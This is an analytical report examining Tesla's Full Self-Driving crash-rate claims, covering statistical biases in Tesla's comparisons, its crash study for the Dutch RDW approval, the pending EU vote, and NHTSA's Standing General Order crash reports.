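The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters. Many of the older vehicles lack AEB and similar features, so the age difference biases the comparison in FSD's favor. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this bias adds to Tesla's ratio, but the February edition gives some idea.

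| Vehicles | Miles per major collision | Distance relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 660,000 | |
| Teslas without crash avoidance features, driven manually | 855,000 | 1.3 times |
| Teslas with crash avoidance features, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.6 times |
| Teslas with FSD engaged | 5.3 million | 2.4 times |

The three factors multiply to eight, and only the last involves FSD. Koopman points out that the group without crash avoidance features consists of Teslas built before Tesla added them in 2014, not new cars with the features switched off. The factor of 2.6 therefore also reflects every other difference between old and new Teslas, including who drives them and where. It probably overstates the effect of AEB and similar features, since AEB mainly prevents one type of crash and roughly halves the number of those crashes.

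These figures fit poorly with Benedetti's correction. If the average US vehicle goes about 2 million miles between airbag crashes (three times 660,000), then manually driven Teslas with modern equipment are hardly better than average, and old Teslas have more than twice the average crash rate. Part of the mismatch could arise because Tesla counts pretensioner deployments as well as airbag deployments. Manual driving may also include more of the difficult miles because drivers use FSD and Autopilot for the easy ones, and Tesla's mileage for its oldest cars may be incomplete. The two datasets don't match well enough to detect a twofold safety benefit by comparing them.

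Koopman found another inconsistency in the first edition. Tesla argues that its oldest cars represent the average US vehicle well because they are about the same age. On non-highway roads, though, these Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for the average US vehicle. Koopman suggests that Tesla owners may be better drivers or use less risky roads, or that Tesla may miss some non-highway crashes. The mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes would also make the Teslas look safer.

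The road mix also favors FSD in the headline figure. In the first edition, 64% of FSD miles were on highways. If the average US driver had the same mix, Tesla's benchmarks for the two kinds of road would give 0.64 / 1.5 + 0.36 / 0.505 = 1.14 collisions per million miles, or one per 877,000 miles. Replacing 699,000 with 877,000 reduces the sevenfold advantage to about 5.6. Correcting for both the road mix and the severity mismatch would reduce it by a factor of almost four, leaving FSD roughly twice as good as the average driver, before adjusting for the age of the cars.

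Even within one type of road, the miles being compared may differ. Koopman objects that Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear, and that interstates are far safer than rural state highways. In one set of Pennsylvania data, state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the turnpike's death rate per mile. Tesla's later submission to European regulators defines highways as limited-access roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, which partly answers his objection. If the FSD report uses the same definition, rural state routes fall into the non-highway group. Koopman also compares Tesla's threefold difference in crash rates between highways and other roads with NHTSA's figure for the rural death rate, which is 1.92 times the urban one, and calls this a 5.7-fold discrepancy. That figure is a poor measure of any bias, because rural roads are not the same as highways and crashes on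 fast roads are more often fatal.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and FSD can switch itself off in sun glare, leaving the human to drive in light that makes crashes more likely. In the February edition, FSD accounted for only about 11% of the miles Teslas covered, so drivers could have used it mostly on easier miles. The people who pay for FSD may also differ from other drivers in age, income and where they live. Koopman expects these differences to favor FSD, which seems likely, but Tesla has not published the data needed to measure them.

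### Crashes missing from the FSD count

Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was active within five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA uses a 30-second window for mandatory crash reports. Tesla's shorter window leaves some crashes out of the FSD count, which biases the crash rate in FSD's favor.

Tesla's five-second rule excludes only crashes in which FSD had been off for more than five seconds before impact, such as when FSD leaves the car in a bad position and the driver takes over but fails to recover. Koopman argues that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard. But if a driver is slow to respond, FSD stays on and the crash still counts.

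Outsiders can't count such crashes, and a longer window would also catch many that had nothing to do with FSD. As an illustration, if drivers turned FSD off once every ten miles and then averaged 30 mph, an extra 25 seconds after each switch-off would add about 90 million miles of manual driving over 4.4 billion miles. At the crash rate of manually driven Teslas, that would produce about 40 major collisions, or 5% of the 830 Tesla already counts. Canceling even a twofold advantage would take another 830, which seems unlikely.

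Tesla acknowledges that the FSD count, like Autopilot's, can miss crashes when a car has no signal or its communications are damaged. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. Police reports record crashes like these, so the missing data lowers Tesla's reported crash rate but not the US average.

Missing the deadliest crashes probably has little effect on the overall crash rate. The US has about 36,000 fatal crashes a year, about 3% of the roughly 1.1 million airbag crashes estimated above. If Tesla's crashes follow a similar pattern, missing every fatal one would lower its count by only a few percent. Less severe crashes in places without coverage could add to the undercount. Koopman also notes that NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's crash reporting.

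The loss is much more serious for deaths, since it could remove a large share of fatal crashes. Tesla publishes no fatality rate for FSD because, it says, a car's sensors cannot detect whether someone has died. Koopman replies that Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA anyway and could also use records from its own insurance business. Tesla nonetheless says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the US. According to Reuters, that estimate assumes that Teslas using FSD replace every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and are at least seven times safer than the vehicles they replace. The estimate therefore uses a ratio based on airbag crashes to predict deaths, although fewer airbag crashes need not mean fewer deaths.

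### The senators' letter and Tesla's reply

On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they object to the severity mismatch, the age of the comparison fleet, the five-second rule and the lost crash data. The letter relies on Reuters and Koopman for these objections and adds no new measurements. The senators suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading benchmark on purpose, but their only evidence is that a better one was available.

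The senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving, and whether it had requested the underlying data. They also want NHTSA to make companies disclose the mileage, road types and method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). A month earlier, when Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing. The commission declined to comment.

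Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, but its published method already addresses some of the criticism. Tesla concedes there that differences between its data and the government's may raise or lower the US average, but does not estimate by how much. Its main defense is that the national comparison isn't essential, because the valid test, in its view, is FSD against manual driving in its own cars. It says the US average "simply reinforces that conclusion."

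This defense supports a much smaller advantage than the headline factor of eight. In the February edition, FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas with crash avoidance features was a factor of 2.4. Koopman agrees that driving with FSD on should be compared with driving with it off, but he doesn't trust the resulting factor of 1.8 on highways. He thinks a fair comparison could even show FSD to be more dangerous, and concludes that the report tells us nothing useful about its safety. His conclusion is fair for the comparison with the average US driver. The comparison within Tesla's fleet avoids the mismatches in severity and most of the difference in the cars' age, though Tesla does not adjust it for weather, time of day or traffic.

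## FSD against manual driving in Teslas, by type of road

Tesla's most detailed comparison of FSD with manual driving comes from its application to offer FSD in Europe. FSD breaks several European rules on driver assistance. For example, it starts lane changes by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and it sometimes exceeds the speed limit it has detected. Under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, a member state can provisionally approve a technology that the rules don't allow if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. Tesla applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, and published eight supporting studies as an online dashboard.

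The crash study compares FSD with manual driving in other Teslas. It counts airbag crashes for both, which avoids the mismatch in severity that inflates FSD's advantage in Tesla's comparison with the average US driver. The study also separates four classes of road, so one can work out how much of FSD's advantage comes from where people use it.

### Crash rates on four classes of road

The figures cover January to October 2025 in North America. Tesla defines highways as limited-access roads, and arterials as other major roads for through traffic, with few driveways or stops. Urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads serve only the addresses along them. The manual group consists of Teslas with crash avoidance features. Rates are airbag crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

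| Road class | FSD: million miles | FSD: crashes | FSD: rate | Manual: million miles | Manual: crashes | Manual: rate | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.118 | 11,409 | 2,430 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 0.144 | 2,511 | 1,153 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 0.383 | 8,258 | 6,275 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
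| Local access | 82 | 49 | 0.597 | 2,812 | 2,810 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |
| All roads | 1,912 | 382 | 0.200 | 24,990 | 12,668 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

FSD has a lower crash rate than manual driving on all four classes of road, and none of the differences is plausibly due to chance. The arterial ratio stands out, but it is based on only 29 FSD crashes.

The results for minor collisions are similar. Tesla defines a minor collision as an impact that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without firing an airbag or other one-use restraint. Cars using FSD had 1,153 of these, three times as many as airbag crashes, so the estimates are more precise. The rate ratios range from 0.41 on arterials to 0.52 on local access roads.

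### How much of the gap comes from the mix of roads

The ratio for all roads, 0.39, is lower than three of the four ratios it combines because of the confounding by road class described earlier. Highways account for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles, and manually driven Teslas crash 3.5 times as often per mile off the highway as on it.

Standardisation removes this distortion by giving both groups the same mix of roads. The manual miles are 45.7% highway, 10.0% arterial, 33.0% urban collector and 11.3% local access. If FSD's miles had the same mix and its crash rate on each class of road stayed the same, its overall rate would be:

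0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 = 0.262 crashes per million miles

Dividing by the manual rate of 0.507 gives a ratio of 0.52. Allowing for chance, the range is about 0.46 to 0.58.

The calculation also works in the other direction, by asking how many crashes manual drivers would have had on FSD's miles:

1,206 × 0.213 + 201 × 0.459 + 423 × 0.760 + 82 × 0.999 = about 753 crashes

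FSD had 382 crashes, compared with 753 expected at manual crash rates on the same mix of roads, a ratio of 0.51. The expected crashes amount to 0.394 per million miles, which is 22% below the manual group's actual rate. A system with no effect on safety would therefore have appeared to prevent 22% of crashes because of the roads it was used on. Road mix explains part of the gap, but FSD's crash rate is still about half the manual rate after adjusting for it.

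Autopilot's advantage over manual driving held up much less well when Goodall's normalisation study adjusted for road type, falling from 43% to 10%. Goodall also made an adjustment of about 11% for the age of Tesla owners, but this would matter here only if FSD users differ in age from other Tesla drivers, and Tesla has not published their ages.

The road adjustment was larger for Autopilot because drivers used it almost entirely on fast roads. Its size was uncertain, though, because Goodall had to use a national estimate, based mostly on milder crashes, that drivers crash 2.01 times as often off the freeway. Tesla has now supplied a much better estimate, from more than 12,000 airbag crashes in its own cars, and it is 3.5. Putting 3.5 into Goodall's calculation in place of 2.01 gives:

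(0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 3.5) / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 3.5) = 0.43

Even if Autopilot had no effect on safety, the difference in road type would have made it appear to prevent 57% of crashes, more than the 43% in Tesla's figures. If 46% of manual driving was on highways, as in Tesla's data, rather than 30%, the apparent reduction would still be about 50%. The comparison is inexact because Goodall divided roads by speed limit and Tesla's new figures come from later cars. But road type alone could well explain all of Autopilot's advantage in those years, though it cannot explain all of FSD's in 2025.

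### What the road classes leave out

Roads of the same class can differ in danger at a given moment. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as unprotected turns and construction zones. It describes its results as associations, not estimates of FSD's causal effect.

To illustrate the size of this problem with made-up numbers, suppose that some conditions, such as rain at night, are three times as risky as other driving on the same class of road. If these conditions make up 30% of manual miles and 15% of FSD miles, a system with no effect on crash risk would have a rate ratio of (0.85 + 0.15 × 3) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 3) = 0.81. Correcting for this would raise FSD's ratio from 0.51 to 0.63.

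Such conditions could explain the whole remaining gap only if they made up about half of manual miles and none of FSD miles, which is hard to believe. But three separate biases, each as large as the one in the example, would multiply to 0.54 and account for nearly all of the gap. There are at least three possible sources of bias: driving conditions, the cars and their owners, and drivers' choices within a trip.

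The cars differ because Tesla limits the FSD group to vehicles with Hardware 4, its newest onboard computer and cameras, but states no such limit for the manual group. The mileage suggests there was none. The manual group drove 25 billion miles in ten months, or 30 billion a year, which is about the annual total Tesla reports for manual driving by its entire US fleet. The group must therefore include many cars several years older than any FSD car in the study.

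Newer cars may have better AEB, but this probably accounts for only a few percent of the gap. In the PARTS data, AEB became only moderately more effective as the technology matured, and it mainly prevents one type of crash. Differences between owners could matter more. People who buy a recent Tesla and pay for FSD may be older or more careful than people who drive a nine-year-old one, or they may live somewhere with safer roads.

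Autopilot may add to the bias. The study's three types of driving do not include it, so Tesla presumably left Autopilot miles out of the manual group. Those were mostly easy highway miles, and removing them would make manual highway driving look more dangerous than it would be if people drove all those miles by hand.

Drivers also choose when to engage FSD within a trip. Someone who has learned that FSD handles a certain junction badly will drive through it manually, so any crash they have there counts as a manual crash. Last-moment takeovers are less of a problem, because a crash still counts as an FSD crash if FSD was on within the five seconds before it. When a driver takes over and prevents a crash, this lowers FSD's crash rate, which is appropriate because the rate is meant to measure the system and its supervisor together.

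Tesla's study of lane changes suggests how strong this selection can be. Tesla restricted the manual group to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD, so the cars and owners were comparable. Between October 6 and November 26, 2025, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million made manually. The collision rate per lane change with FSD was therefore about 1% of the manual rate on highways, and it was 5% on other roads.

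A 99% reduction is too large to be the effect of FSD alone. FSD's overall rate of minor collisions on highways is still about half the manual rate, and another car can hit a Tesla even during a perfectly executed lane change. A more likely explanation is that drivers make their hurried and evasive lane changes by hand. Some lane changes that FSD started may also count as manual because the driver took over partway through, and Tesla does not explain how it classifies these.

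Comparing crash rates by road class within the same group of owners would have removed most of the difference in cars and owners, but drivers would still have chosen when to engage FSD. It would be better to compare all driving in Hardware 4 cars that have FSD, whether or not it was on, with all driving in Hardware 4 cars that don't have it. Tesla should have the data for this but has not published it.

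### Whether FSD improved between 2024 and 2025

FSD's advantage grew over time, which is some evidence that it is not all due to selection. In Tesla's figures for January to October 2024, FSD had 106 airbag crashes in 422 million miles. At that year's manual driving rates, the same miles would have produced about 158 crashes, a ratio of 0.67. A year later the ratio was 0.51, a somewhat larger change than chance would usually produce.

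| Road class | FSD rate, 2024 | FSD rate, 2025 | Manual rate, 2024 | Manual rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.510 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 0.672 | 0.383 | 0.775 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 1.039 | 0.597 | 1.021 | 0.999 |

In 2024, FSD was no better than manual driving on local access roads and only slightly better on urban collectors. Tesla released FSD version 13 at the end of that year, and FSD's crash rates on all three classes of non-highway road then fell by about 40%. Only the fall on urban collectors is clearly more than chance. The highway rate rose by 17%, but the 2024 figure comes from 29 crashes, so the rise could easily be chance.

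FSD's advantage grew while FSD mileage rose about 4.5-fold and the non-highway share of those miles rose from 32% to 37%. If the advantage came only from people using FSD on easy miles, wider use should have reduced it. Better software is the simplest explanation for the growth, but a change in owners could also explain it, because most of the people using FSD on Hardware 4 in 2025 can't have been using it the year before.

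The improvement did not hold on local access roads in October 2025, the last month in the data. FSD had 15 airbag crashes there, or 1.16 per million miles, against 1.03 for manual driving. At the average rate for the year, it would have had about 8. One outlier of this size among 16 combinations of road and quarter could be chance, but Tesla was switching from version 13 to version 14 at about that time, so later figures would be useful.

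### Applying American crash data to Europe

All of these FSD crashes happened in North America, and Europe's roads are safer. Manually driven Teslas with crash avoidance features have 38% to 45% fewer airbag crashes per mile in Europe than in North America, depending on the type of road. FSD's North American crash rates are therefore not much lower than those of manually driven Teslas in Europe.

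| Road class | Manual rate, Europe | FSD rate, North America | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.117 | 0.118 | 1.00 (0.83–1.21) |
| Arterial | 0.252 | 0.144 | 0.57 (0.39–0.84) |
| Urban collector | 0.454 | 0.383 | 0.84 (0.72–1.00) |
| Local access | 0.619 | 0.597 | 0.96 (0.72–1.29) |

The table can't show how FSD would do on European roads. Tesla presents it as evidence that FSD is at least as safe as European drivers even on more dangerous roads, which would be a strong point if the roads themselves explained the higher American crash rates. But part of the difference may come from how Americans drive when FSD is off, and that would not carry over to FSD in Europe.

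The American and European versions of FSD also differ, and RDW stressed in its statement on the approval that they are not comparable. It was presumably warning against judging the European version by American accidents, but the warning applies equally to favorable American crash rates.

There is little direct evidence from Europe. Before the approval, Tesla's trained drivers covered about a million miles with FSD in European countries without a collision. Ordinary Europeans driving Teslas manually would average about 0.25 airbag crashes and 0.8 minor collisions over the same distance, so they would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having neither. The result rules out FSD with a trained driver being very dangerous, but it can't show whether that combination is twice as safe as manual driving or somewhat less safe.

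Tesla also drove repeated test routes through Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, and reports that FSD handled over 99% of 230,000 junctions, crossings and other situations without the safety driver stepping in. There were no safety-critical events. The routes were deliberately difficult, with hundreds of test situations on each run, so a failure rate of just under 1% still meant 2,267 failures over 611 runs, which covered about 22,900 km. That is about one intervention every 10 km, or somewhat fewer if a single intervention could count as a failure at both a junction and its traffic light. FSD's low crash rates therefore depend on people stepping in when necessary, which could be several times an hour on routes like these.

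Because crashes are rare, Tesla also relies on indirect measures such as how often automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates. In North America, AEB activated 73% to 84% less often per mile with FSD than with manual driving. Tesla reasons that AEB activates only when a crash is imminent, so fewer activations mean fewer near misses.

Its own data suggest that AEB activations are a poor substitute for crash data. The reduction in AEB activations is larger than the reduction in airbag crashes on every class of road, so it overstates the benefit. Away from highways, AEB also activates 73% to 97% more often per mile in manually driven Teslas in Europe than in North America, even though the European cars crash about 40% less. Narrower streets or different AEB settings might explain this, but the activation rates would still rank the two continents in the wrong order.

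### The Dutch approval and the dispute over the data

RDW approved FSD on April 10, 2026, making the Netherlands the first European country to allow it. Electrek (2026) reports that the test program included 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and over 4,500 scenarios on a test track. RDW concluded that FSD, when used correctly, contributes positively to road safety.

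Tesla froze the crash data in October 2025 and spent several months checking it with the regulator, RDW. They checked whether each crash happened under FSD or manual driving, whether any crash appeared twice, and whether the records matched the cars' telemetry. This is an improvement over Tesla's earlier figures, which contained duplicated crashes and invalid mileage. According to *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026), RDW's data experts also re-ran Tesla's statistical analysis. Such checks can catch errors in counting and arithmetic, but they don't make FSD miles and manual miles comparable.

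RDW's baseline avoids one of the problems with the American crash study, in which old cars distorted the comparison. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes using data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD. Alvarez adds that RDW compared these with test cars running FSD on European roads. However, the test cars drove too few miles for a useful crash rate, and the people in them were not typical owners.

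On June 15, 2026, Reuters reported on correspondence between Tesla and European regulators that it had obtained through public-records requests. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) summarizes the findings. Tesla opened the Dutch approval process in November 2024 with a letter claiming that more use of the system leads to safer roads. The letter linked to Tesla's own safety report, presumably the quarterly Autopilot figures, since the FSD report did not yet exist. After the Dutch approval, Tesla also approached Sweden's regulator.

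*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a slide in which Tesla told regulators that cars using FSD go more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. Most of the researchers Reuters consulted had already called this comparison misleading. Their criticism concerns Tesla's public claims and does not apply to the comparison by road class, which avoids the mismatch in crash severity and much of the difference in the cars' age.

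The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament the next day that the disputed statistics were open to question but had "played no part" in RDW's positive assessment. He refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. It said it had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also run its own tests, and that it considers FSD at least as safe as comparable systems already in use (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

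These statements can all be true. Tesla could have sent RDW both misleading marketing figures and a more careful crash study, and RDW could have ignored the marketing figures. But being as safe as comparable systems is a lower standard than reducing crashes. BMW and Ford already sell hands-free highway systems in Europe, and matching their safety would show a benefit only if those systems reduce crashes.

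Since the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, has challenged RDW's statement that correct use of FSD improves road safety, in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). That statement covers only correct use, but crash rates also depend on people who use the system badly. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* adds that regulators have not seen convincing data that assisted driving improves safety more than AEB and lane departure prevention, which are already mandatory. Tesla's crash study addresses this point because the cars in its manual group have those features. Whether the study is convincing depends on how much of the remaining gap one attributes to selection.

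On June 12, ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) urged national governments not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered a list of questions and there was meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads. A few days later, the minister said that about 40,000 Teslas had driven a combined 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands without notable incident, Gore-Langton reports.

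That is about 15 million miles. Manually driven Teslas in Europe average about four airbag crashes over that distance. If there really were none, that is mildly encouraging. But it is unclear what counts as a notable incident, and Dutch roads may be safer than the European average.

ETSC's demand for Dutch evidence is realistic. If FSD halves airbag crashes, showing this reliably would take roughly 100 million miles, or about 15 months at the pace of the first two months. A smaller benefit would take much longer to detect. The evidence would also need to include miles and crashes by road class for both manual driving and FSD, or it would have the same problems as Tesla's older figures.

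### Where the EU vote stands

The Dutch approval is provisional. Nearly a dozen other countries, mostly smaller ones, have also approved the system nationally, and a committee of the member states must now decide for the whole EU. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that this committee meets behind closed doors and would rely on a single national approval.

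The EU vote on FSD has taken longer than Tesla hoped. In *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, Loupia (2026) reports that the committee set aside only 25 minutes for FSD at its October 6 meeting, with no vote. The European Commission then moved the next meeting to December 15, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026).

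In the meantime, Tesla tightened driver monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving to satisfy France, Germany and other critics. It also cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, which RDW approved in early November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the Commission has confirmed that further safety changes are needed before EU-wide approval. Tesla's changes may well make the system safer, but they also make it less like the one in the company's crash data.

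Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had been one of the most vocal critics, but on December 4 its transport minister said the country would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the system's performance in France more closely. A rejection on December 15 would invalidate the national approvals, including the Dutch one.

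## Crash reports filed under the federal Standing General Order

All the FSD crash rates so far rely on Tesla's own count of its crashes. The main outside check is a public file of crashes involving automation, which NHTSA has compiled since 2021 and which covers all the major carmakers. But the file contains no mileage, and Tesla redacts the most useful parts of its reports.

### Which crashes companies must report

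NHTSA collects these crash reports under its *Standing General Order 2021-01*, issued on June 29, 2021. It received the first Level 2 report three weeks later. The order applies only to the companies it names, currently 106 manufacturers and operators, and NHTSA expects about 43 of them to report Level 2 crashes in a typical year. Drivers and independent dealers do not have to report.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the rules now in force. A company must report a crash on a US public road if its Level 2 system was engaged during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and if at least one of these things happened:

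- someone died
- someone went to a hospital for treatment
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

The reporting requirement applies regardless of which vehicle was damaged or who was at fault. If another driver rear-ends a Tesla using FSD and only the other car's airbag deploys, Tesla still has to report the crash.

"Engaged" also includes a failed attempt to switch the system on within the 30 seconds before the crash. At 60 mph a car covers half a mile in that time, so some reported crashes happen well after the driver has taken over. NHTSA chose the long window to allow for the handover between system and driver, and for drivers' confusion about which is in control.

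A company must report within five days of learning about a crash, whether or not it has verified the facts. It can learn of the crash from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### The 2025 changes and the order's present status

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The latest amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, and changed several rules for Level 2 crashes.

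| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment only | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Towed vehicle only | Report within five days | No report |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

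NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion.

Dropping towing as a reporting trigger matters more for studying trends. A carmaker's count could have fallen after June 2025 with no change in safety, and a rise since then understates the growth in comparable crashes. Some press articles still list towing as a trigger.

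The order is set to run until April 2028. NHTSA also needs clearance from the White House budget office to collect the information, and the last clearance, from March 2023, was for three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA requested three more years with no changes to the order. Companies are still filing reports, and the public data include crashes from as late as September 2026. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

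Most of the 14 comments on the renewal were supportive. Consumer Reports (2026) supported renewing the order for the full three years. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, but NHTSA refused. NHTSA also rejected a proposal to drop Level 2 systems from the order, because the reports had informed many investigations.

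### How many crashes there are

Each row in NHTSA's files is a report, and one crash can have several, so counting crashes takes some work. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, explains that an updated report keeps its original number but gets a new version. The agency tries to link reports of the same crash, but the link can fail if the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. NHTSA expects updates for about 9% of Level 2 crashes under the current rules. The old rules required an update within ten days for all of the most severe crashes, so a count of rows would have included many of them twice.

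Companies have also sometimes reported Level 2 crashes as involving more automated systems, and vice versa. NHTSA is working with them to correct these errors. Its charts exclude crashes where the company listed the system type as unknown.

Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) merged the archive with the release available that July and kept only the latest version of each report. It found 3,763 Tesla crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, leaving roughly 660 for all other carmakers combined. By September, Tesla's total was close to 4,000.

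| January to June of | Tesla crashes reported |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 180 |
| 2023 | 261 |
| 2024 | 269 |
| 2025 | 476 |
| 2026 | 826 |

The monthly count reached 207 in May 2026, 209 in June and 236 in July, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Electrek points out that May alone exceeded the 157 crashes reported for 2021, but reporting that year began only in July.

The latest months in any release are incomplete. When Electrek added the newest data in July, the May count rose by 139, so two thirds of May's crashes had been missing from the previous version. A drop in the most recent month is therefore weak evidence that crashes fell.

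NHTSA's forecast is a rough check on these counts. The agency expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year from all companies and calls this consistent with what it has been receiving. Electrek's figure for the first half of 2026 implies only about 1,900 reports a year across the industry, if Tesla's share is still 85%, but July's pace implies about 3,300. Growth and late reports could explain most of the difference.

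### Why better data can look like worse safety

Tesla's 85% share doesn't mean its systems cause 85% of Level 2 crashes, because a company can report only the crashes it hears about. Teslas send an alert when an airbag deploys, and Tesla can then check remotely whether Autopilot or FSD was on. A carmaker whose cars don't send this data may not learn of a crash unless the owner complains, and the complaint may not mention whether the system was on.

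Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same number of miles. The first learns of 95 from its cars, while the second learns of only 20, from complaints and lawsuits. The first appears almost five times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe.

This difference in how many crashes carmakers hear about could account for a large part of Tesla's share. If the other carmakers hear of only one in five of their reportable crashes and Tesla hears of all of them, the true number for the others would be about 3,300, and Tesla's share would fall from 85% to 53%. The one-in-five figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real proportion. But telematics (data the cars transmit) was a major source of reports in the first data release, in June 2022. CarExpert reports that of 392 Level 2 crashes, 258 came to light through telematics and 139 through complaints or claims,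 with some crashes having more than one source.

Even connected cars detect some kinds of crash better than others. NHTSA notes that a company may learn of an airbag deployment almost immediately without learning whether anyone was hurt. A car that knocks down a pedestrian at low speed may not deploy an airbag, so Tesla could miss the crash unless someone tells the company. Tesla's count is probably most complete for airbag crashes, though in a few of those the car sends no alert.

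The missing reports make comparisons between brands nearly useless. They matter less for tracking one brand over time, as long as its cars and reporting practices stay the same.

### What Tesla redacts

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system is designed for, and the written account of the crash. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the account in 99.9% of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of theirs. Tesla has argued that publication would harm it financially.

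Without the version field, the public can't separate Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes. This is a serious loss because the two systems work on different roads and their mileage has changed at different rates. Electrek thinks FSD is behind most of the recent growth. The public data can't confirm this, but it is likely, given how much FSD mileage has risen and that Tesla no longer offers Autopilot on new cars.

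The remaining fields still allow some reports to be matched to local news. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, describes doing this by city, vehicle, outcome and time of day. One match is a crash in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, on July 12, 2026. State police said a Tesla turning left failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. Tesla's report records a left turn at 20 mph and lists the system as "Verified Engaged", meaning Tesla had confirmed from the car's data that the system was on.

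A match like this identifies the crash but doesn't show whether the system or the driver made the turn, because "engaged" only describes when the system was on. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

The redactions stop outsiders from checking whether NHTSA or Tesla has drawn the right conclusions. NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, so it can still look for defects.

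### Early warning or a safety comparison

NHTSA does not collect data on how many cars each company has on the road or how far they drive. It describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects, which doesn't require crash rates. For example, five reports of cars hitting parked fire trucks are a reason to investigate, however many miles the fleet drove.

When NHTSA renewed the order in 2026, it declined to add mileage to the required reports because doing so would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. It can still ask for mileage during an investigation. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, senators called for companies to disclose mileage when they make public safety claims. Electrek complains that only Tesla has the mileage figure needed to judge whether its rising crash count is bad news.

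The argument that reporting mileage would be a burden is weak for Tesla, which already totals its FSD miles for its own publications. It is stronger for carmakers whose cars don't transmit data, since they may not know how often drivers use the system. If these companies had to report mileage, their crash rates would also be misleadingly low, because the rates would include all their miles but only a small fraction of their crashes.

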